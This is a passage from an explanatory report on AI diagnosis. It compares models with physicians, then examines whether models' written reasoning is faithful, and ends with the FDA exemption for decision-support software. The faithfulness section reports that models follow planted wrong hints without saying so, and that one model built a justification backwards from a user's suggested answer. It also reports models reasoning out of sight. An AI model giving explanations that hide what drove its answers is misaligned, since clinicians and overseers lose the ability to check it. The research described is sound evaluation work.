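At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the two physicians diagnosed 42 and 38 correctly. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at triage and at the emergency doctor's assessment, but not at admission.

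This is good evidence that a model can give a useful second opinion from messy, real notes. It is weaker evidence about working from first symptoms, because the triage record included a "presumptive diagnosis" as well as the complaint, the nurse's note and the vital signs. By the time of admission, the notes also contained the admitting team's assessment and plan, so a reader could partly repeat what the doctors already thought. The two physicians had the same notes, so the comparison is fair, but 81.6% is a poor estimate of what o1 could do without them.

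The experiment also included only two physicians, who specialised in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine and never saw the patients. Every patient in the sample was ill enough to be admitted, so the experiment could not measure how often o1 would suggest a serious disease for someone who could safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, rather than name the disease. The researchers described the model's performance as "superhuman" in the 2024 title but dropped the word from the title in *Science*.

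### Twenty-one models and a stricter rule

Rao and colleagues tested models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case starts with the patient's history and adds examination findings and test results in stages. Along the way, the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous topics. After each stage, they received the next part of the case whether or not they had answered correctly. Each model went through every case three times.

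According to Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model in the study named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time and failed on the differential more than 80% of the time. The paper's claim about differentials is slightly weaker, with failure rates "often exceeding 0.80".

The questions in this study were "select all that apply", and a model failed a question if it missed any correct option or chose any incorrect one. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key, with one student per answer.

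No physicians took the test, so nobody knows how often they would have failed by the same rule. Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study to compare models with people. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have worsened the results of some of the newer models.

### The same list passes and fails

Suppose that a question about the woman from the flight offers eight possible diagnoses and asks which belong in her differential. The answer key has four. A model also selects four, but not quite the same ones:

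| Option | In the answer key | Selected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia | Yes | Yes |
| Collapsed lung | Yes | Yes |
| Strained chest muscle | Yes | No |
| Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | No | Yes |
| Asthma | No | No |
| Acid reflux | No | No |
| Shingles | No | No |

A scan later shows an embolism. The model's list includes the exact diagnosis, so it gets a Bond score of 5 and counts as a success under Brodeur and colleagues' rule. The list fails under Rao and colleagues' rule because it omits the strained muscle and adds pericarditis, even though six of the model's eight decisions match the key. A doctor might well defend including pericarditis, since it also causes pain on breathing in.

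Each rule has a different weakness. A list containing only "embolism" would get a Bond score of 5, although stopping at one disease so early would be poor practice. If the woman turned out to have pericarditis, the answer key would get a low Bond score.

A high failure rate can also coexist with fairly good answers. If a model decides correctly about each of eight options 82% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right in only

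0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20, or 20% of questions.

Its failure rate is then 80%. A question about the final diagnosis usually has a single right answer, so a model has fewer ways to fail it. The form of the questions therefore explains part of the difference in failure rates between differentials and final diagnoses.

Rao and colleagues' other results confirm that the models earned substantial partial credit. Average accuracy over all the questions was between 81% and 90%, depending on the model. The researchers also calculated a combined measure, the PrIME-LLM score, by plotting a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon. The score is the pentagon's area as a share of the largest possible area. With *r*₁ to *r*₅ for the five accuracies in order, this works out as

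(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) ÷ 5.

Grok 4 scored 0.78. With 20% accuracy on differentials and perfect answers to everything else, it would have scored (3 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.68. To reach 0.78, it must have earned at least 45% of the credit for differentials, and probably much more.

The formula also exaggerates differences between models. A model with the same accuracy *r* on every kind of question scores *r*², so accuracies of 80% and 88% become 0.64 and 0.77. The published scores run from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring would produce most of this wider spread, which Rao and colleagues present as a sign that PrIME-LLM reflects differences in reasoning that plain accuracy hides. The models' rankings by PrIME-LLM and by plain accuracy were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

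Scoring explains most of the gap between the two headlines, but perhaps not all of it. Even with partial credit, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses. The models may be weaker early in a case, or experts may disagree more about what belongs on a list of possibilities than about a diagnosis that tests have confirmed. Having doctors answer the same questions would help separate these explanations.

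Rao and colleagues' preferred explanation for the weakness is that models settle on one answer too soon, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their failure rate cannot show this, because it treats a list that is too long the same as one that is too short. Brodeur and colleagues' results on cannot-miss diagnoses are more relevant, since they count only omissions. o1-preview did about as well as the doctors on that measure, which supports neither a special weakness nor a clear advantage.

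### Making the program ask

In both studies, someone else chose which facts the model received. Working through a case also involves choosing what to find out. Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s difficult cases into a test of this ability in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint that Microsoft released in June 2025.

Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or program being evaluated can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case report and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. An order for a "CBC" (complete blood count) gets a result, but "blood work" is too vague. The Gatekeeper does not interpret findings or give hints.

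Published cases don't include results for every test that someone might order. In pilot studies, the Gatekeeper answered requests for missing results with "Not Available", which revealed that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it invents could still be skewed towards typical findings, as in the hindsight audit described earlier, even if no single reply looks like a leak.

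Another model, the Judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The evaluation also adds up costs, counting each round of questions as a $300 visit and pricing each medical test from a large American health system's list. Ordering everything at once is therefore expensive, whereas o1-preview could do so freely in Brodeur and colleagues' cases.

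### Five roles for one model

Microsoft's own system for this test is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It has one language model play five doctors:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses |
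| Dr. Challenger | Looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the favourite |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that are just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After a structured debate, the panel decides to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. Any new finding goes back to the panel for another debate. Dr. Hypothesis's list explicitly records the changing state that separates a model of reasoning from a plain predictor, although the language model simply writes the list's probabilities as text.

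In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the MAI-DxO panel, pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been poisoned by something in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

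The preprint's main results were these, with o3 as the model behind every version of MAI-DxO:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models attempted all 304. The models tended to do better on the recent cases, so this difference does not explain the gap in performance. Most of the recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain it either.

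The panel raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, though the gain from combining several panels was significant. Weaker models benefited more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. The physician Yesil (2026), discussing the later version of the study in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, likewise commented that most of the performance still comes from the underlying models.

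With o3, the panel's clearest benefit was lower cost. Some of the saving may have come simply from telling the model to economise, because the prompt for o3 without the panel told it to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention money. The published versions of MAI-DxO differ in what they may ask or spend, but all use the same panel of doctors, so comparing them cannot show whether a particular doctor, such as Dr. Challenger, makes any difference.

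### Were the doctors at a disadvantage?

Critics soon objected to the comparison with physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was good at finding "zebras", medical slang for rare diseases, rather than the common diseases doctors mostly see. It also noted that the physicians were all generalists who had to work without search engines, colleagues or textbooks.

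Nori and colleagues had conceded much of this in the preprint. They had banned searching because participants could have found the published cases online. They agreed that generalists would refer many such patients to specialists, but argued that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, and asked whether a program with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. They also acknowledged that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease, because every patient in the test had something seriously wrong. Testing it against better-equipped doctors would not solve this problem.

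The version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 included new data that addressed two of the objections. On the 304 hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Physicians without these materials were right 22% of the time, according to Park's *Better Than a Doctor* (2026), written for a South Korean news site. Access to textbooks and the internet therefore seems to help physicians a good deal, but it closed only a small part of the gap with MAI-DxO.

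The researchers also added more ordinary cases from American emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. This result matters more for everyday medicine. The physicians did far better than on the published cases, while the program did about equally well on both. Its advantage was still 33 percentage points, down from 47, so it does not depend entirely on rare diseases.

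Park cites TechCrunch's criticism that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals leave cases this difficult to specialists or teams. MAI-DxO beat a single generalist in a simulation, but the results don't show how it would compare with the specialists or teams who would actually treat such a patient.

The *Science* paper also tested the panel with a newer model. A Chinese column, *A Top Journal Vindicates the "AI Doctor"* (Zimubang, 2026), describes a patient from the paper who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on neurological causes, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. The case shows how a panel can reach a diagnosis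 that a single model misses, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Microsoft is starting a study of the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose emergency records Brodeur and colleagues used.

### Other comparisons, and newer models

Several other groups have compared models working alone with physicians. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists these among others:

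| Test | What counted as correct | Physicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 published hard cases | Diagnosis in the top ten | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Text consultations with actors as patients, 159 scenarios | First diagnosis | 66% | 78% |
| Consultations with actors, including images and heart tracings | Diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
| Simulated emergency visits, 311 cases | Diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |

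The models did better every time, by 10 to 15 percentage points. These margins are much smaller than Microsoft's, which suggests that the size of a model's lead depends heavily on the cases and on how the doctors had to work. For instance, the physicians held the consultations by typed chat, which was unfamiliar to them.

The simulated emergency visits are the closest to Microsoft's test, because the system had to request examinations from an electronic record. It requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the physicians requested 38.3%. Both reached the right diagnosis at much higher rates, so a correct diagnosis often followed an incomplete work-up. Having only eight possible diseases made it easier to guess correctly from partial evidence. The patients' side of the conversation also came from discharge summaries, so it may reflect hindsight.

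Accuracy is also a poor measure of how severe a model's errors are. The same supplement describes NOHARM, a test of 31 models on 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on tests of medical knowledge.

Newer models have since replaced all those named in these studies. o1-preview dates from September 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues noted that o3 had already superseded it when their paper came out. Rao and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and found that newer releases generally did better within each family. Models built for reasoning averaged a PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, against 0.67 for the others. The leading models of late 2026 would therefore probably score higher on the same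 cases.

A September 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5 answered every matching question correctly, and the models' overall scores equalled or exceeded those of a mid-career physician. But on questions that required combining a patient's history, the stage of pregnancy and test findings, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below a chief physician. Only two doctors took the examination, so the gap may reflect one specialist's skill as much as the models' limits, and the result can depend heavily on which doctor the models are compared with.

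## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its diagnosis?

A language model's written reasoning is plausible if it convinces a clinician, medically correct if its facts and inferences are right, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. R-IDEA scores and comparisons with physicians' annotations measure only plausibility and correctness.

The model described earlier answers "embolism" because of a scan order, but gives the woman's oestrogen and fast heartbeat as its reasons. This rationale is plausible and correct but unfaithful. If the model adds that one in a hundred long-haul passengers gets a clot, the rationale is also incorrect, since the true figure is nearer one in 5,000, but a busy doctor may still find it plausible.

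### Prompting GPT-4 to reason like a doctor

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, tried to make a model's reasoning easier for doctors to check. They took diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and removed the answer options. Each of their five prompts asked for a different style of reasoning and included two worked examples. These are the shares of correct answers:

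| Style of reasoning | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive (matching findings to diseases) | 48% | 77% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Analytic (working through the physiology) | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

GPT-4's accuracy with ordinary chain of thought did not differ statistically significantly from its accuracy with any of the other reasoning styles. Savage and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can imitate clinicians' reasoning without becoming less accurate.

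A model's imitation of diagnostic reasoning can be superficial. In one worked example of Bayesian reasoning, a woman may have a fat embolism (fat in the bloodstream) after hip surgery. The probability starts at 0.05%, then rises to 5% because of tiny spots of bleeding in her skin, to 10% because she is confused and to 60% because of the operation. The example gives no sensitivity or specificity for any of these findings, so a model that copies it learns to write rising percentages without applying Bayes' rule.

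Savage and colleagues argue that a doctor can use such a rationale to judge whether the answer is right. They checked 100 of GPT-4's rationales and found false logical statements in 65% of those with wrong answers, but in only 18% of those with right ones. (They also report an average of 0.11 false statements per right answer, which is impossible if 18% contained at least one.)

If these rates applied to 100 answers of which 78 were right, about 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones would come with a faulty rationale. An answer with a faulty rationale would therefore have about a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 22% for all answers and about 11% for those without a fault. This is useful to a doctor who can recognise the faults.

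A model's written rationale does not show that the model used it to reach the diagnosis. Savage and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have explained its answers afterwards in whatever style the prompt requested. GPT-4 was similarly accurate with all five prompt styles, which fits this explanation, but they also suggest that it may already have been as accurate as the information in the questions allowed. Either way, a faulty rationale can be a sign that the answer is wrong, perhaps because a wrong answer is harder to defend with true statements.

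### The errors of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and users can read all of it. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, present this kind of reasoning as a solution to the black-box problem. In their test, the model answered 93 of 100 MedQA questions correctly, and a clinician on the team examined the seven errors.

In one case, the model recognised that a clot had suddenly cut off the blood supply to a patient's leg, but it chose surgery as the next step and left out the heparin that should come first. In another, it correctly attributed a patient's flushing to the drug niacin, but recommended a different drug instead of treating the flushing. It also identified an enzyme correctly but wrote that the enzyme's maximum speed was high when it is low, and picked the wrong option that matched this mistake. Only two of the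 seven errors were mainly about the diagnosis. In one of these, about a newborn with green vomit, the clinician thought the model had fixed on a typical bowel obstruction and given too little weight to findings that did not fit.

Longer chains of thought were more likely to end in a wrong answer, and Moëll and colleagues suggest treating chains under 5,000 characters as more trustworthy. But the study had only seven errors, too few to establish a threshold, and hard questions may cause both long reasoning and mistakes.

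Reading the chains of reasoning shows where each argument goes wrong, which could help a doctor reject the answer. The researchers didn't test whether the faulty sentence caused the wrong answer, which would have required correcting it and letting the model continue. They also concentrated on the wrong answers, so we don't know how many of the 93 right ones came with flawed reasoning.

### Planting a hint

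One test of faithfulness introduces an influence that the researchers already know about:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, conclude that the hint probably influenced it.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

An explanation that omits an influential hint is unfaithful, however sound its medicine. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test on 100 MedQA questions with hints as blunt as "The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the results were these:

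| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

A model that follows such a hint may simply be trusting the user, but its written reasoning is unfaithful when it presents a medical argument as its reason. Afolabi and colleagues used fixed text patterns to search for acknowledgements of the hint, so they may have missed some subtle ones, but probably too few to explain why two of the models hardly ever mentioned it.

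Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but still followed it in 80% of cases, so a model can disclose an influence without resisting it. *MedOmni-45°* (2025), a medical benchmark built around misleading prompts, therefore scores models separately on accuracy, on acknowledging the hint and on resisting it.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried hinting at option B by showing the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B. When then asked a question with a different correct answer, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but it had almost no effect to report.

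Physicians who only read a model's answers would be unlikely to discover any of this. In the same study, five physicians rated the three models' replies to 30 questions patients had posted online. They flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings for each model.

Real notes contain subtler hints, such as a colleague's opinion. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) disguises its hints as a colleague's view, a patient's belief or local practice. Another language model reads the reasoning and classifies how it used the hint. Its instructions separate reasoning that relies on the hint from reasoning that mentions it only at the end, to check an answer already reached from the clinical evidence. Under the same instructions, a model that reaches the hinted option without mentioning the hint counts as uninfluenced. That may be wrong,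 because a hint can influence an answer without being mentioned, which is what the test is meant to find. Detecting this influence requires comparing the answer with the model's answer to the same question without the hint.

The result also depends on which text the researchers read. Many models produce a reasoning trace and then a shorter reply for the user. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) added false statements to 1,153 medical questions and found that the trace mentioned them far more often than the reply did. A doctor who sees only the reply could miss an influence that is visible in the trace.

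All these experiments used a planted influence. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues also found explanations invented after the fact in responses to realistic prompts without planted hints. How often this happened varied widely between models.

### Cutting or altering the written reasoning

Another group of tests leaves the question alone and changes the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues introduced several of these in 2023, including one that *MamaReason* (2026) describes as early answering, in which researchers cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer immediately. In this invented example, two models read about the woman from the flight after a clear chest X-ray, and both eventually answer "embolism":

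| Reasoning kept | Model 1 answers | Model 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Embolism | Pneumonia |
| "She has a cough and a slight fever." | Embolism | Pneumonia |
| The same, plus "But her X-ray shows no inflamed lung." | Embolism | Pneumonia |
| The same, plus "A clot would explain the sudden breathlessness." | Embolism | Embolism |

Model 1 gives the same answer whether or not it writes anything, whereas Model 2 needs the whole argument to reach its answer. Researchers can also insert a mistake into the reasoning, such as "Her X-ray shows an inflamed lung", and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the text, the answer should often change to pneumonia. *Lie to Me* (2026) also lists paraphrasing, which checks whether the model depends on the exact wording rather than its meaning to a reader.

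*MamaReason* uses a simpler method and looks at each point in a saved chain of thought for the diagnosis stated so far. This shows when the diagnosis appears in the text, but the model may have been ready to give it earlier, as Model 1 was.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five non-medical or general tasks, but only 24% were on MedQA. For Grok 4 with reasoning turned on, MedQA had the highest share of necessary steps of any task, at 48%. The paper attributes o4-mini's low figure to concise medical reasoning with few separate steps, and Grok 4's high figure to medical questions that require a model to combine several findings. These explanations conflict, so it is hard to say how medical questions in general affect faithfulness.

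Cutting a model's written reasoning can test whether the model uses it, but cannot show that unused reasoning is inaccurate. Model 1 might compare pneumonia and embolism internally and then describe that comparison accurately. Cutting the description would not change its answer, because the model had already made the comparison.

### Removing a clinical finding

If a model cites the woman's fast heartbeat as a reason for suspecting embolism, deleting the heartbeat from her note should affect its answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested this by having each model give up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. (The review of rubrics describes the experiment as redacting reasoning steps, but the researchers redacted the evidence behind them.)

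They also report that deletions "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", which they take as a sign of unfaithfulness. This misreads their own figures. For GPT-5, the published numbers imply that deletions changed about 5% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Because 92 answers had been right and only eight wrong, the deletions harmed more answers than they corrected, and average accuracy fell by two percentage points.

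Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model said which clinical concepts its answer relied on, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

In their worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini's answer depends on a diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect from the case, but not when they removed the small jaw and cleft palate. They also count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cited concept that changed the answer when removed. It is unclear what they removed, because the syndrome was the model's own conclusion and does not appear in the printed case.

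Explanations can be faithful even when percentages like these are low. For Program B, the simple program described earlier, a list of its five findings would be a perfectly faithful explanation. Yet deleting any one finding lowers the output only from 0.88 to 0.73, and the program still answers "embolism", so none of the five would count as a cause by this test.

Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed 21% of right answers but 40% of wrong ones. They suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The same problem may also explain the difference, because an easy question may contain several clues that each point to the right answer, so losing one changes nothing. Consistent with this, removals changed more answers on harder questions. Some changes may also be random. One model, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of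 repeated runs of an unedited question, so the changes after 28% of removals could be mostly chance.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question without one piece of information, and collected 50 answers to every version. This lets them detect a change in how often a model chooses an option, even if its most common answer stays the same. If *p* is an option's share of the answers before the edit and *q* its share afterwards, the effect of the missing information is

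effect = Σ *q* ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

summed over the options. If a model's answers split 90% to 10% between two options before the edit and 60% to 40% after it, the effect is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.31. An edit that changes nothing has an effect of 0. The researchers then measured how often the explanations cited each piece of information as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two, so it is high if a model mostly cites the information that affects its answers.

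One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is anorexic, insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and meals, and the model has to choose a long-term treatment. These are three of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Information | Effect on the answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
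| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than anything else in the question, yet Claude's explanations never mentioned it. It may be sensible to consider her mental state when choosing her treatment, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the answer depended on it.

Across 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges were wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is unreliable. The method also works less well when findings are related, because a model can sometimes infer a deleted finding from the others. All three models are old, but the example is still good evidence that an explanation can leave out the most influential fact in a case.

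### When the right option disappears

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the patient descriptions unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions, and six models answered both versions using a chain of thought.

Every model did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The article's text and table give different figures for the other three models. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the medical problem would do equally well on both versions, so a drop suggests that it relies on familiar patterns of answers.

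This tests robustness, meaning whether performance holds up after a change that should not matter. It is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers never compared the written reasoning with whatever determined the answer. If a model wrote "None of these fits well, so I will choose the closest" and then did so, its explanation would be faithful even though its answer was wrong. Another model could correctly choose "None of the other answers" and give a reason that played no part in its choice.

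The change also makes the task harder in one respect. In the paper's example, the correct answer was originally "Reassurance". A model could find it by ranking it above the alternatives, but in the altered version it has to rule out every remaining option. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen. Even so, a drop from 81% to 43% is a good reason not to rely on Llama's original score.

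*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models' written diagnostic reasoning varied across clinically similar cases. This inconsistency makes the written reasoning less dependable, but each explanation could still accurately describe how the model reached that diagnosis, since it may have reasoned differently in each case.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the company. A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network to approximate the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as a symptom. For a given prompt, they traced which features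 activated which others. They then suppressed some of those features in the original model to check whether its output changed as they expected from the trace.

One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

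The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the model's features for it became active. Pregnancy activated them most strongly, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, so the model represented at least two candidate diagnoses before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

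This is much better evidence of an intermediate hypothesis than any written rationale, because removing the hypothesis changed the question the model produced. After answering, the model also wrote that the case "strongly suggests preeclampsia", so on this point its explanation matched the hypothesis the researchers found inside the model.

In another case, it was less clear whether the written reasoning matched what happened inside the model. A 45-year-old man had become tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles swelled in the evenings. The model chose to ask about chest pain. Its written justification listed heart conditions that chest pain could indicate and explained how it would change the urgency. Inside the model, the swelling and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. But none of his symptoms strongly activated the features for acute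 coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain was in the two conditions.

They also found the model writing unfaithful reasoning, though on an arithmetic problem rather than a medical one. The model had to find a cosine that it could not calculate directly and multiply it by five. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as its value for the cosine. A medical equivalent would be a doctor reading a colleague's suggestion of pneumonia and then interpreting an ambiguous X-ray to fit it.

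The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose to publish successful examples. Even in those, the traces capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers could not explain, for instance, why the model used the user's suggested answer at all. The pregnancy case was a textbook example with an obvious diagnosis, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against treating it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

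The case also shows that a model can work through a hypothesis without writing it down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This finding is not specific to diagnosis. If it also holds there, a model could diagnose a difficult case correctly but write only a line or two of reasoning, leaving a doctor little to check.

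### Doctors' accounts of their own reasoning

Doctors' explanations, like those of the medical students, can also be reconstructions. Moëll and colleagues use the distinction between intuitive and analytical thinking in doctors to judge DeepSeek-R1, but a written chain of thought looks analytical even if the model reached its answer by something closer to pattern recognition.

It would therefore be unfair to expect a model's explanation to be a complete record of its workings. But nobody knows how doctors would compare on these tests, because Afolabi, Bolla, Matton and their colleagues ran them only on models. A doctor who cited five findings to support a diagnosis of embolism would probably keep it if one finding were removed, and might also score close to 10%.

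Models are at least easier to test than doctors, who would recognise a patient they had already been asked about. Matton and colleagues could ask a model the same question 50 times, then remove one finding and ask another 50 times, and earlier answers didn't affect later ones.

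## Can clinicians use a program's stated reasons to catch its mistakes?

American law assumes that they can, given enough information and time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that clinicians don't rely mainly on the program. An exempt program can reach doctors without FDA review of its accuracy, so the doctor's check replaces the regulator's. This would probably not satisfy London, who defends opaque programs only if researchers have validated them.

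### What the exemption requires

The current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which came out on January 29 and replaced a version only 23 days old. It is not binding, but it explains how FDA interprets the Act. A program escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
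3. It gives a health professional recommendations and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently.

The exemption therefore matters most for programs that work with text. A program that reads an X-ray is a device, but one that reads the radiologist's written report may not be. A pulse of 104 in a triage note counts as medical information, while a continuous heart tracing counts as a pattern. FDA gives the example of a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against this program, even when the program names a single disease, if the alternatives are highly improbable and a clinician reviews and finalises the result.

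To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the program's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- what information the program needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
- how they built and validated the program, in plain language, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- the relevant facts about the patient in question, including any missing or unexpected data

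Most of this describes the program in general, so it could help a doctor decide whether to use the program, but not whether the program is wrong about the woman from the flight. FDA adds that users benefit from seeing how the program applied its logic to an individual patient, for instance how it matched the patient's results to the criteria in a guideline. MYCIN could have shown this easily. A language model can write the same kind of account without having followed the reasoning it describes, and in its recommendations for this criterion, FDA doesn't ask developers to show that the stated basis produced the answer.

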